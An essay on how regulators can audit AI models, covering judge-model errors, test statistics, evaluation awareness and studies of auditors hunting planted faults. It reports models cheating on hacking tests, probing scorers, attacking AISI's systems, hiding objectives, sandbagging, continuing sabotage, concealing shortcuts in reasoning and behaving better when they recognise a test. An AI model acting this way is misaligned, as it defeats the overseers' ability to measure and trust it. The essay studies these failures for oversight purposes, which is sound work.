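Souly and colleagues simulated a version of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, working as a research assistant inside the company. They supplied the system prompt and tools because the auditor model could otherwise invent suspiciously convenient tools or fail to act like a realistic user. They varied the purpose and method of the research, whether it threatened to replace the target model, and whether the target worked alone.

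The judge model flagged a small share of the runs as sabotage. People read a subset of the flagged transcripts and found that every flag in it was a false alarm, mostly because the target had reasonably justified a less than ideal choice. AISI reviewed by hand the cases flagged in its larger April 2026 suite of 297 scenarios and likewise attributed them to judge errors.

AISI also added a test in which a different model had begun the sabotage and the model being tested could continue it or correct it. Claude Mythos Preview continued it 7% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 never did.

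### AI as verdict and AI as instrument

If AISI had published the judge model's flags as its findings, it would have accused models of sabotage without good evidence. The claim that AI must do part of the checking can mean that AI should produce the verdict in this way, or, much more modestly, that AI should gather evidence while a named person weighs it and signs the opinion. Shark takes the modest view, in which people set the standards, interpret the results and make the final decision. The scale argument supports only this view, because a regulator may need thousands of tests to assess a model but issues one opinion.

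Regulators of financial auditors also take the modest view. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) states that the human auditor is always accountable. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* places full responsibility on the firm and the engagement partner, who leads the audit.

Amended US standards clarify the partner's duty of care in supervising and reviewing an audit (Federal Register, 2024). The PCAOB's *Staff Update on Outreach Activities* (2024), which is not a rule, describes how firms apply such duties to AI. Whoever uses the tool remains responsible for the results, and supervisors must review the work as diligently as if no AI had been involved. The PCAOB's chair thinks AI can do only part of an auditor's job (Hood, 2026, *PCAOB's Logothetis*).

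These rules determine who is responsible for a mistake, but they don't make anyone better at spotting one. The FRC gives the example of a tool that finds and summarises leases in a set of contracts. An auditor might mistake its output for a complete summary of the contracts and never look for other obligations. A regulator could just as easily take "no sabotage found" to mean that the system is safe.

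Human reviewers may also lack the skill to check AI's work. In the PCAOB's *From One Acorn to a Thousand Forests*, board member George Botic says that junior auditors learn judgement by doing the basic work that AI is taking over, and he questions how they will later be able to review what the AI has done.

It can also be hard to tell where gathering evidence stops and judging it begins. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that tasks that seem clear-cut involve many judgement calls, such as how to build a test environment and how to interpret what happened in it.

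Souly and colleagues told their auditor model that its ultimate goal was to find misalignment. When given a harmless task about improving a model's mathematics, the auditor sometimes changed it to training models to do pupils' homework for them instead of helping them learn. The models being audited sometimes refused to take part. Anyone who saw only the refusal rate might have concluded that these models objected to mathematics research. The person who signs the opinion therefore needs the auditor's instructions and the transcripts as well as the scores.

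An AI tool does not have to be flawless. The FRC accepts that a firm may tolerate more errors from a tool if using it makes the audit as a whole less likely to go wrong than other methods would. That seems the right comparison for AI regulators too. A judge model that misses a fifth of the faults in 100,000 records may still find far more of them than people who have time to read only 300 records.

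### Who checks the checker

One objection is that an AI checker needs checking too. If another AI checks it, that AI also needs checking, and so on without end. Shark calls this the infinite regress problem.

Senator Alben Barkley raised the same objection to financial auditing in 1933, as Botic recounts in his PCAOB speech. Colonel Arthur Carter, an accountant, was urging a US Senate committee to require independent audits, and Barkley asked him who would audit the auditors. "Our conscience," Carter replied. That answer looked inadequate after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, and in 2002 Congress created the PCAOB to inspect audit firms. In 2025 it carried out over 200 inspections, which covered parts of more than 880 audits.

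The PCAOB's chair acknowledges in *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference* that its inspectors pick a non-statistical sample of audits and infer from it how well a firm's whole system works. He wants them to examine the system more directly. So the chain of financial checkers ends with a public body that has legal powers and looks at a sample, and nobody had to prove that this body was infallible.

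A chain of AI checkers can also end with people checking a sample. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) describes a system that reviews research on how people and AI work together. Agents built on GPT models select the papers and extract the data, and an agent built on Claude rechecks 30 random papers at each of three steps. The Claude agent agreed with 90% of the decisions at the first screening and 83% at the full-text review. The researchers also checked 30 papers at each step themselves, and they call their own check a sanity check, not a formal reliability study.

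If a person checks 30 random decisions and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 9.5% at the 95% confidence level, because a system with that error rate has about a 5% chance of getting 30 decisions in a row right (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05). Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 error-free checks.

A better reply to the objection is that a chain can end in something people can verify without trusting any of the AIs in it. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes such a chain in mathematics, where AI agents translate theorems into a formal language and a mechanical check verifies the result. According to the paper, an agent working alone may secretly skip work, but the agents cannot mark a theorem as verified if it fails the check. Only a human expert can override a failed check, for instance when the source contains a misprint. People must also decide matters such as which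 definitions to use.

When an AI auditor reports a fault, a regulator can check the report even if the auditor is opaque. If the auditor reports that a shop's agent sent one customer's details to another, for example, an inspector can open the log, find the message and compare the addresses. Anthropic likewise regards individual findings of bad behaviour as informative, however reliable the summary scores are. But if the auditor reports no faults, the inspector has no message to check, and the regulator has to know how often that auditor misses faults.

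## The case that testing cannot establish safety, whoever does it

When an auditor finds no problems, the regulator has only a list of tests that the system passed. Some researchers think no such list can show that an opaque system is safe, whether people or AI checkers ran the tests. They argue that nobody can explain why a pass should predict later behaviour, that the worst failures may be too rare for tests to catch, and that some systems behave differently once they recognise a test.

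### No theory connects the tests to later use

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that regulators have misunderstood why tests work for other products. A US safety standard requires cars to withstand a crash at 35 miles per hour. By Newton's second law, F = ma, the force of an impact depends on the car's mass and how sharply it slows down, so a car that passes should also withstand any slower collision. According to the paper, drug trials work similarly. Pharmacologists know that a dose's effect depends on body weight, so they can apply a trial's results to later patients of similar weight. In both cases, regulators can use a causal theory to choose which tests to run and to infer from a pass what would happen in untested cases.

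Nobody has such a theory for a neural network, which may rely on any pattern in its training data that helps it produce the right output. Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a regulator that tests a talking toy with three dangerous requests and three safe ones. The toy refuses the dangerous requests and accepts the rest. But only the dangerous requests contain the word "help", so a toy that had learned only to refuse requests with that word would also get a perfect score. It would still give a child instructions for building a bomb if the child's request didn't include the word.

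Real models have learned rules nearly as crude. The paper cites models that tended to answer yes to any question containing the words "Do you see a".

Stanovsky and colleagues conclude that nobody can know whether a set of tests, however large, indicates future behaviour. That seems too strong. If the toy's rule gives the wrong answer to 1% of children's real requests, then testing 300 of those requests, drawn at random, has a 95% chance of exposing the fault (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

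Their argument about repeated testing is stronger. A developer whose model fails can adjust it and try again until a version passes. Suppose every new version still mishandles 1% of requests. Each has about a 5% chance of passing 300 fresh tests, so after 14 attempts the developer has an even chance of at least one pass. A regulator therefore needs to know how many versions failed before the one it is assessing.

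A mathematical proof would cover every input at once. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford proved several properties of 300-neuron networks from a prototype system for preventing aircraft collisions. Stanovsky and colleagues consider such proofs hopeless for large language models. Even proving that a model always starts a sentence with a capital letter is an NP-complete problem, a type for which nobody knows a method that stays fast as the problem grows.

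### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

Regulators can approve a medicine without knowing how it works, a point the philosopher Alex John London applied to medical AI in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone understood how it relieved pain, and lithium's effect on mood is still unexplained. US law requires evidence that a new drug is safe and effective, including well-controlled trials, but it doesn't require an explanation of how the drug works.

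Stanovsky and colleagues foresee this objection. They accept that approved drugs have side effects nobody can explain. But they reply that when a drug or a car causes harm, scientists correct the theory and regulators correct the rules, whereas deep learning has no theory to correct.

Their own example of thalidomide counts against their argument. The drug, used for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in thousands of infants. By their account, the US drug regulator responded by demanding more rigorous trials, stricter safety tests and proof that drugs work. These are improvements in testing, and a regulator can demand them without any new theory of how a drug acts.

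Car crash tests also failed to reveal a deadly danger in airbags. In the 1990s, airbags powerful enough to protect an average man in a severe crash killed children and small adults in slow collisions they would otherwise have survived. Regulators learned of this from deaths on the road and rewrote the standard.

So a regulator can rely on testing without a causal theory if the cases it tests are a fair sample of the cases that follow. Drug trials come reasonably close to meeting this condition, because human bodies change slowly, the molecule stays the same and doctors mostly prescribe it for specified conditions. A hiring tool comes close as well. A general-purpose model doesn't, because its uses vary so much and its developer keeps updating it. Stanovsky and colleagues are probably right about that kind of model, but the reason is that nobody can sample its future uses.

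### Failures too rare to catch

Even a perfectly fair sample can miss a rare failure. Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of cases. The chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after n passes, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

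p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n tests without a failure, a regulator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The cost rises quickly if a person has to spend five minutes on each result:

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, with no failures | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2,500 hours, or 1.4 working years |
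| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 250,000 hours, or about 140 working years |

Even at a failure rate of one in a million, a service that handles 10 million requests a day would fail ten times a day. If the testers find a single failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and they need another 1.7 million tests without a second failure to bring it back to one in a million.

The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, calculated that such cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more often than human drivers. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to drive that far.

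An AI checker removes most of the reading. Suppose a judge model goes through all three million records and wrongly flags 1% of the sound ones. People then have 30,000 flags to read, which takes 2,500 hours instead of 250,000. But the judge model also misses some real failures. If its miss rate is m, it catches failures in only p(1 − m) of the cases, so three million records without a confirmed failure give a weaker bound:

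p ≈ 3 / (n(1 − m)).

A miss rate m of 20% raises the bound by a quarter, and one of 90% raises it tenfold, to one in 100,000. If m is unknown, the clean records put no limit on p, so the regulator has to estimate m first, which is also hard. An average miss rate can mislead, because a judge model might catch nearly every rude answer but miss every subtly falsified figure. In that case m is 1 for such figures, and no number of tests can put a limit on how often they occur.

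The bound applies only if real use has the same mix of cases as the test. Suppose a model fails only when a user pastes in a long contract. If long contracts appear in one in 10,000 test cases but one in 100 real requests, the model will fail 100 times as often in use as it did in testing.

Testing is still useful despite these numbers. When the worst outcome is a mistaken refund of 50 euros, a regulator may be content to rule out failure rates above one in a thousand, and a small team can read 3,000 results in a few weeks. Testers can also look where they expect trouble instead of sampling at random, as the automated audits do. This finds faults much faster, and those faults can justify rejecting a system. But a targeted search that finds nothing doesn't yield a failure rate, because nobody knows how much more likely failures were in the places the testers searched. Random tests are better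 for estimating how often a system fails.

One objection is that society also licenses human drivers after a test of less than an hour, which reveals nothing about rare mistakes. Stanovsky and colleagues answer a similar objection by saying that the law holds people to account afterwards, whereas punishment cannot reform an AI system. But punishment can reform the developer. A better answer may be that driving examiners rely on much that they never test. They can assume that a candidate fears injury and would recognise a child in a raincoat, because nearly all adults do. Nobody has comparable knowledge about a new model.

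### Systems that can recognise a test

All these calculations assume that a system behaves the same way whether or not anybody is testing it. That is true of a medicine, but Volkswagen's diesel cars were programmed to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them.

From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with engine software that could detect an official emissions test. The laboratory test followed a fixed pattern, which the software identified from the steering, speed, air pressure and time since the engine had started. The software ran the pollution controls properly during a test but cut them back on the road.

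In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Their May 2014 report, commissioned by the nonprofit International Council on Clean Transportation, showed that the two Volkswagens emitted up to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, while the third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year and carried out a recall that didn't fix them. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators said they would not certify its new diesels without an explanation. About 11 million cars worldwide contained the software used in the deception.

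Researchers caught Volkswagen's emissions cheating because they measured the cars in ordinary use. More laboratory tests of the same kind would not have caught it. The researchers did not use AI or read the software.

Language models are harder for a regulator to assess than those cars. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the rule on purpose, and investigators could later find it in the code. A model may learn similar behavior in training without anyone intending it, and investigators would have no line of code to find. Regulators also have a legal limit for nitrogen oxides and an instrument to measure them, but they have neither for dishonesty.

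Models are getting better at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. These results show that models can recognise tests when asked, but not whether they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

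How often a model spontaneously remarks that it is being tested is a poor guide to how often it recognises a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites AISI's comparison of two Claude models. When AISI asked after each interaction, Opus 4.6 recognised tests far more often than the older Opus 4.5, at 45.5% against 12.5%. But it mentioned them spontaneously less often, at 2.3% against 11.0%. An evaluator who had only the spontaneous remarks would have wrongly concluded that the newer model recognised tests less often.

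White-box access gives only limited help. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models and found that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from ordinary ones by reading each model's internal activity. But a prompt can come from a test without the model noticing. Donnelly and colleagues tested whether such tools could detect when a model does notice. They trained an open model to print a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it took a request for a test, without saying so in its written reasoning. None of the three families of tools they tried for reading internal activity, all built without knowledge of the sign, could reliably predict when it would appear. This model's behavior was trained in, but the model relied on conspicuous cues, so detection might well be harder in a real case.

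### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model's ability to recognise a test doesn't undermine the result if the model behaves the same way regardless. The evidence on whether models do so is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models' remarks about tests had little effect on what they did, and another that found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. But it also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

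*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be careful with earlier findings that suppressing a model's recognition of tests changes its safety-related behaviour. In the open model QwQ-32B, Feng and colleagues held steady the 5,000 neurons whose activity changed most when the model remarked on a test. The remarks almost disappeared, and the model refused fewer harmful requests. But some of those neurons also contribute directly to refusal, and when the researchers preserved that contribution, about half of the lost refusals came back. Much of the apparent effect of test recognition therefore came from interfering with refusal.

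Newer models may be more sensitive to signs that they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a November post on the forum LessWrong, reports an experiment on a task built to tempt models into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt opened with a line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

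Anthropic audited Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released alongside Fable 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, an AI judge found signs in the model's internal activity that recognizing a test had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company reported neither the size of the effect nor whether it made the model behave better or worse. Without this information, a regulator can't tell how far to discount the audit.

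Evaluators can test models under more realistic conditions, as the West Virginia researchers did with cars. They can run audits inside real software, or take a real conversation, remove the last reply and have the new model write its own. Li and colleagues tested the second method, which researchers at OpenAI had proposed. They found that how test-like a conversation looked still depended on which model had written the original replies, even after they replaced the last nine messages. Using real conversations also requires the developer's cooperation and raises privacy questions.

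Realistic testing can also be dangerous. AISI's *Incident Report* covers agents that acted against real people and organisations. It explains that, to find out what models can do, AISI tests them with open internet access and some safety filters disabled.

### Cheating, and records that conceal it

A test is also worth little if the record of it is wrong. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported on tests of hacking ability, in which a model has to break into a simulated computer system and find a hidden string of characters, within set rules. Every model that AISI checked tried to cheat in some runs, by searching the internet for solutions, attacking machines outside the exercise, or probing the scoring software for the answer. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the number of models at five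 and GPT-5.4's rate of attempted cheating at 14.1%. On one task that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems.

More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than others, so AISI suspects that the details of training matter more than raw ability. Successful cheating makes a model look more capable than it is. This overestimate at least errs on the side of caution when a regulator is worried about hacking, but it is dangerous when the regulator needs to know whether an agent can do a job properly.

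When asked afterwards, the models did not consistently report their attempts to cheat, and they described them as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the attempts either. AISI used a judge model to find cheating and treats the resulting counts as a lower bound. It also has people review the transcripts behind its published capability results and knows of no cheating they missed, but it has no way to count cheating that nobody noticed.

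Training can also make written reasoning less informative. In October 2026, Google published an estimate of how direct training pressure on a model's written reasoning affects what it writes (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). Google analysed a small existing run that was not part of any production model. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure, the mentions stayed roughly constant.

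An evaluator who counted the mentions would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown by about a quarter. The evaluator could not detect the mistake from the transcripts alone. A regulator would need outside-the-box access to the training records to learn that training had put pressure on the reasoning.

Some records don't depend on what the model writes about itself. The surrounding software can log each command an agent runs, and AISI learned of the attempt on its systems from a security alert. Evaluators still have to read such records closely. When peralice skimmed the runs that an automated grader had marked as cheating, the grader seemed to be wrong. Closer inspection showed that Fable 5.2 had described its solutions as using slightly different numbers from the ones in its code.

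### Restricting uses and watching after release

Stanovsky and colleagues, who distrust tests, would regulate uses of AI instead of models. In uses where a malfunction would be too serious to tolerate, such as medical devices or border control, a person would have to oversee the system's decisions and be accountable for them, however well the model had scored on tests. Products whose malfunctions society can tolerate, such as games or spam filters, would carry a warning label like those on cigarettes, and users would decide whether to use them.

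A regulator could apply this rule without predicting anything about a particular model. But the rule relies heavily on the human overseer, who, as Stanovsky and colleagues acknowledge, may approve whatever the model suggests. It also fits some systems badly, because nobody can approve an emergency stop half a second before a collision. A strict version would ban the brake component even if it saved lives. The regulator would need the statistics that Stanovsky and colleagues distrust to find out whether the component saves lives, unless engineers could put a readable limiter around it. The labels have a similar problem, since a warning that a product may fail is not much use to a buyer who can't learn how often it fails.

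Regulators can also accept that pre-release tests are incomplete and monitor the system after release. The service with 10 million requests a day handles three million in about seven hours. Its developer could release a new version to 1% of users first, and the regulator could order its withdrawal if failures exceeded a set rate. The cases would come from real use, so nobody would have to argue about whether the test resembled real use.

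Somebody still has to find the failures in those records, which means relying again on the judge model, with its miss rate. A major update also restarts the count. Monitoring suits only harms that people can survive and repair while the regulator learns about them. Stanovsky and colleagues cite thalidomide as a warning of the harm people can suffer when a danger is discovered only after release.

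### Requiring models that people can read

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), by the Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, argues against using opaque models at all for high-stakes decisions. Rudin argued that any explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model perfectly would make the model unnecessary. She also found that readable models usually predict about as well as opaque ones on tables of data with meaningful columns, such as age and number of past offences, despite the common belief that they predict less well.

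One of Rudin's example models predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. These rules are about as accurate as COMPAS, the opaque tool that ProPublica audited. Rudin proposed that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model when a readable one performs equally well.

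A judge could read those rules in a minute and might object that they treat young men differently from young women. Even a careful reader can't tell from the rules how often they are wrong. That takes data on real defendants, so a readable model needs testing too. But by reading the model, the regulator can see what it will do in a case that nobody tested.

Later work has strengthened Rudin's argument as it applies to data in tables. In 2022, Rudin, Lesia Semenova and Ronald Parr argued that when many different models are about equally accurate, a simple one is likely to be among them. The argument is harder to make for images. Rudin and colleagues built classifiers that justify an answer by pointing to similar parts of training pictures, but other researchers then showed that what such a network treats as similar may not look similar to a person.

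A regulator could therefore require readable models for bail, credit and perhaps hiring without giving up much accuracy, or make developers show that no readable model performs as well. Nobody has a readable model that can hold a conversation or write software, so requiring one for general-purpose agents would amount to a ban.

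## How well people and AI auditors find hidden faults

A regulator that allows general-purpose agents on the market has to rely on auditors that miss some faults, so it needs to know how many they miss. It can't learn this from naturally occurring faults, because when an auditor reports three problems in an ordinary model, nobody knows how many the model had in total.

Researchers can test how well auditors find faults by planting one. One group trains a model to misbehave in a particular way, and another group tries to find the flaw without being told what it is. The first group knows the flaw, so it can count hits and misses. It can also give the same model to people and to AI auditors. This is the fairest comparison available, although a planted fault may be easier or harder to find than one that arises by accident.

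### Four human teams and one hidden objective

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an exercise in which four teams of researchers investigated a specially trained version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second AI that scores answers to imitate human judgement. Anthropic's trainers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high marks to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught Haiku about all 52 and trained it to exploit 47 of them. Haiku also exploited the other five, which suggests it had learned a general aim of scoring well with reward models, not just 47 separate habits. The trainers also taught it never to admit this aim.

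The teams knew none of this. After an open investigation, they received one example of the odd behaviour. They had to explain its cause and list the model's other behaviours with the same cause. The trainers graded their answers.

The three teams that had a sample of the model's training data succeeded, and the fourth, which didn't have the data, failed. The successful teams made their breakthrough when they found the few documents in the sample that described the reward models' errors.

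With three successes in four attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 19% to 99%. Anthropic also warns that a real model's fault may not trace back to a small set of documents. Still, the result is encouraging for regulators because they can order developers to hand over training data.

The teams relied on AI tools to different degrees. Some of their methods involved only typing text to the model and reading its output. They chatted with the model and listed its quirks, or asked it to rate its own character (it rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy). They also wrote the start of its answer as if it were writing a private note, and the model's continuation sometimes mentioned taking care not to discuss reward models.

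The best-performing team used a sparse autoencoder, the kind of learned network Anthropic used to find 30 million features in another model. One researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with worrying behaviours, looked through the features that became active, and found the crucial documents within 90 minutes.

Anthropic later found that semantic search, which ranks documents by how close they are in meaning to a query, retrieved such documents just as well from the same sentence. So this success did not depend on looking inside the model. Semantic search usually relies on a learned model too, but anyone can check its results by reading the documents. The autoencoder had a clearer advantage when the query was a recipe with misplaced chocolate. The search returned only more recipes, while the autoencoder's active features included some about reward models' errors. The researchers switched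 those features on and off and confirmed that the features caused the model to add the chocolate.

People planned these investigations and interpreted the results, and they used the learned tools mainly to decide where to look.

### AI agents attempt the same search

In July 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported giving the same challenge to an AI auditor that could chat with the model, search the training data and use interpretability tools. Single runs found the hidden objective 13% of the time. The auditor tended to fixate on its early hypotheses, and it sometimes lost track of a long investigation in ways that a person wouldn't. When the researchers ran many copies in parallel and had an agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

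If each run has an independent 13% chance of success, ten runs have a 75% chance of including at least one success (1 − 0.87¹⁰). But a regulator with ten conflicting reports still has to recognise the right one. The 42% figure is more useful because it accounts for combining the reports.

Both rates are lower than the human teams' three out of four, but four teams are too few to show that people are better. The AI auditor's rates may also overstate its ability, because the researchers used the same challenge while developing it. Agents are much easier to measure than people, however, because researchers can restart an agent as often as they like, whereas a person who has learned the answer can't retake the test.

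The project produced two other agents. One wrote tests for a behaviour that a researcher had described, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from those without it. The other held hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything worrying. It uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

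### Fifty-six models with known faults

Testing an auditor on one model with one hidden behaviour gives little evidence of how it will do on others. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 56 models built from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in ordinary conversation, while others depend on the context. For example, one model subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but treats everyone else normally.

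The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours by training one set of models on conversations that demonstrated it and another set on invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to admit the behaviour, using either a milder or a stronger method, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. According to the March 2026 summary by Sheshadri and colleagues, the document-trained models admitted their behaviour on about 51% of test prompts before this second round of training and about 2% after the stronger method.

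The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In each run, it investigated one model until it had written 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), then narrowed its findings to ten guesses. Another AI decided whether any guess matched the planted behaviour. The researchers ran 16 audits of each model with each of 13 sets of tools, 11,648 in total, which is more than a group of people could feasibly do.

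When the agent could only chat with the model and write system prompts, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs (the March summary gave about 37%). Three black-box tools let the agent write the first words of the model's answer, have the model write the user's next message, or have it continue plain text outside any conversation. These tools made almost no difference until the researchers added a helper model that wrote many varied prompts for each tool and returned all the results.

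| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| One of the three black-box tools, without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Writing the start of the answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Continuing plain text, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Summaries of Petri audits | 30.9% |
| Altering internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

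Even the best of these tool sets missed the planted behaviour in 42% of runs. The scoring was also generous, because a run counted as a success if any of its ten guesses was right. A regulator given those ten guesses would still have to find out which one was correct.

The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the milder concealment training. They lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with the stronger concealment training.

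The most striking improvement came on a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. In the March figures, the basic agent never identified this behaviour, while an agent with an activation oracle identified it 88% of the time. An activation oracle is a model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. The current paper reports success in 1 run in 16 without the oracle and 14 in 16 with it. But two of the black-box tools with helpers succeeded in 15 runs in 16, so the auditor did not need the model's weights to find this fault.

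None of the white-box tools helped with the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers. The agent did much better with a tool that had the model write the user's messages, finding the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. The model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which led the agent to test how the model treated people from different companies. This agent gained little from white-box access, though Casper and colleagues may be right that such access allows stronger audits in general.

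How the researchers had trained a model mattered at least as much as the tools. Averaged over all the tool sets, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document-trained models with the milder concealment training, but in only 22.2% on conversation-trained models with the stronger kind. On this second group, the agent did worse with nine of the 12 added tools than with chat alone, and no tool improved its success rate by more than 2.1 points. A regulator can't tell in advance which of these models a real system will resemble, so it can't infer the auditor's miss rate from any of these figures.

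A stronger auditor would probably do better. Anthropic has released far more capable models than Haiku 4.5, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect further work on the agent to raise its scores too.

### Evidence that the agent had but did not use

An auditor can fail even when its tools produce the right evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues checked separately whether each tool's output contained enough information to identify the planted behaviour. Tools that did well on this check often failed to help the auditing agent, a problem the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

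One reason is that the agent neglected useful tools. The agent never used the plain-text tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper. When the agent could write the start of the model's answer, it often chose words that the model would probably have written anyway. The helpers raised the success rate partly by doing this work for the agent.

Tools could also distract the agent. When it read summaries of Petri audits, it questioned the model about a third as often as the basic agent did. In half of those runs, it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which was not one of the 14 behaviours. It identified models that put animal welfare first in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 for the basic agent. But the summaries helped it identify models that deferred to users who were wrong, which it did in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for the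 basic agent.

Sometimes the agent read the evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. One model grew steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation. The Petri summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. A sparse autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

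A regulator therefore has to test an AI auditor and its tools together on planted faults, rather than judge the auditor by its list of tools. People might make some of the same mistakes, but nobody has tested human teams on all 56 models.

### Line-ups that include sound models

Every model in AuditBench has a planted fault, so the benchmark can't measure how often an auditor would report a fault in a sound model. Two other studies included sound models.

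In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lightweight version of the audit that Anthropic runs before it releases a model. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to hide it. They also included two models that were not saboteurs. An internal version of Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He classified all five models correctly.

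The AI auditor's overall summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had found evidence against the other two, and its notes on individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage. But it lost those flags when it combined thousands of results, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. The researcher recovered them by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

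The comparison was somewhat unfair to the AI auditor, because the two sound models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. Treutlein and colleagues say the AI auditor's scores would have exposed all three saboteurs if the sound models had behaved as well as a released one. The human auditor, Samuel Bowman, was also unusually well prepared. He co-wrote the study and plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, so a regulator's new recruit might not do as well.

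People did much worse on faults that someone had worked to conceal. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave a team of three or four people five models, two of which hid their abilities during tests. After 160 person-hours, the team had classified only one model correctly. It missed one of the faulty models and wrongly flagged all three sound ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models, it classified two correctly, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin.

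The opposing team had given the models without hidden faults odd habits to make them look suspicious, which most developers would have no reason to do. Taylor and colleagues also caution that error rates based on one team and so few models aren't reliable. Even so, the study gives little reason to think that skilled people with enough time will find whatever an AI auditor misses.

### Reading the neurons directly

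People might need AI auditors less if they could read a model's parts themselves. For years, many researchers thought single neurons were too confusing to study. For example, a well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, which added a second learned network to the investigation.

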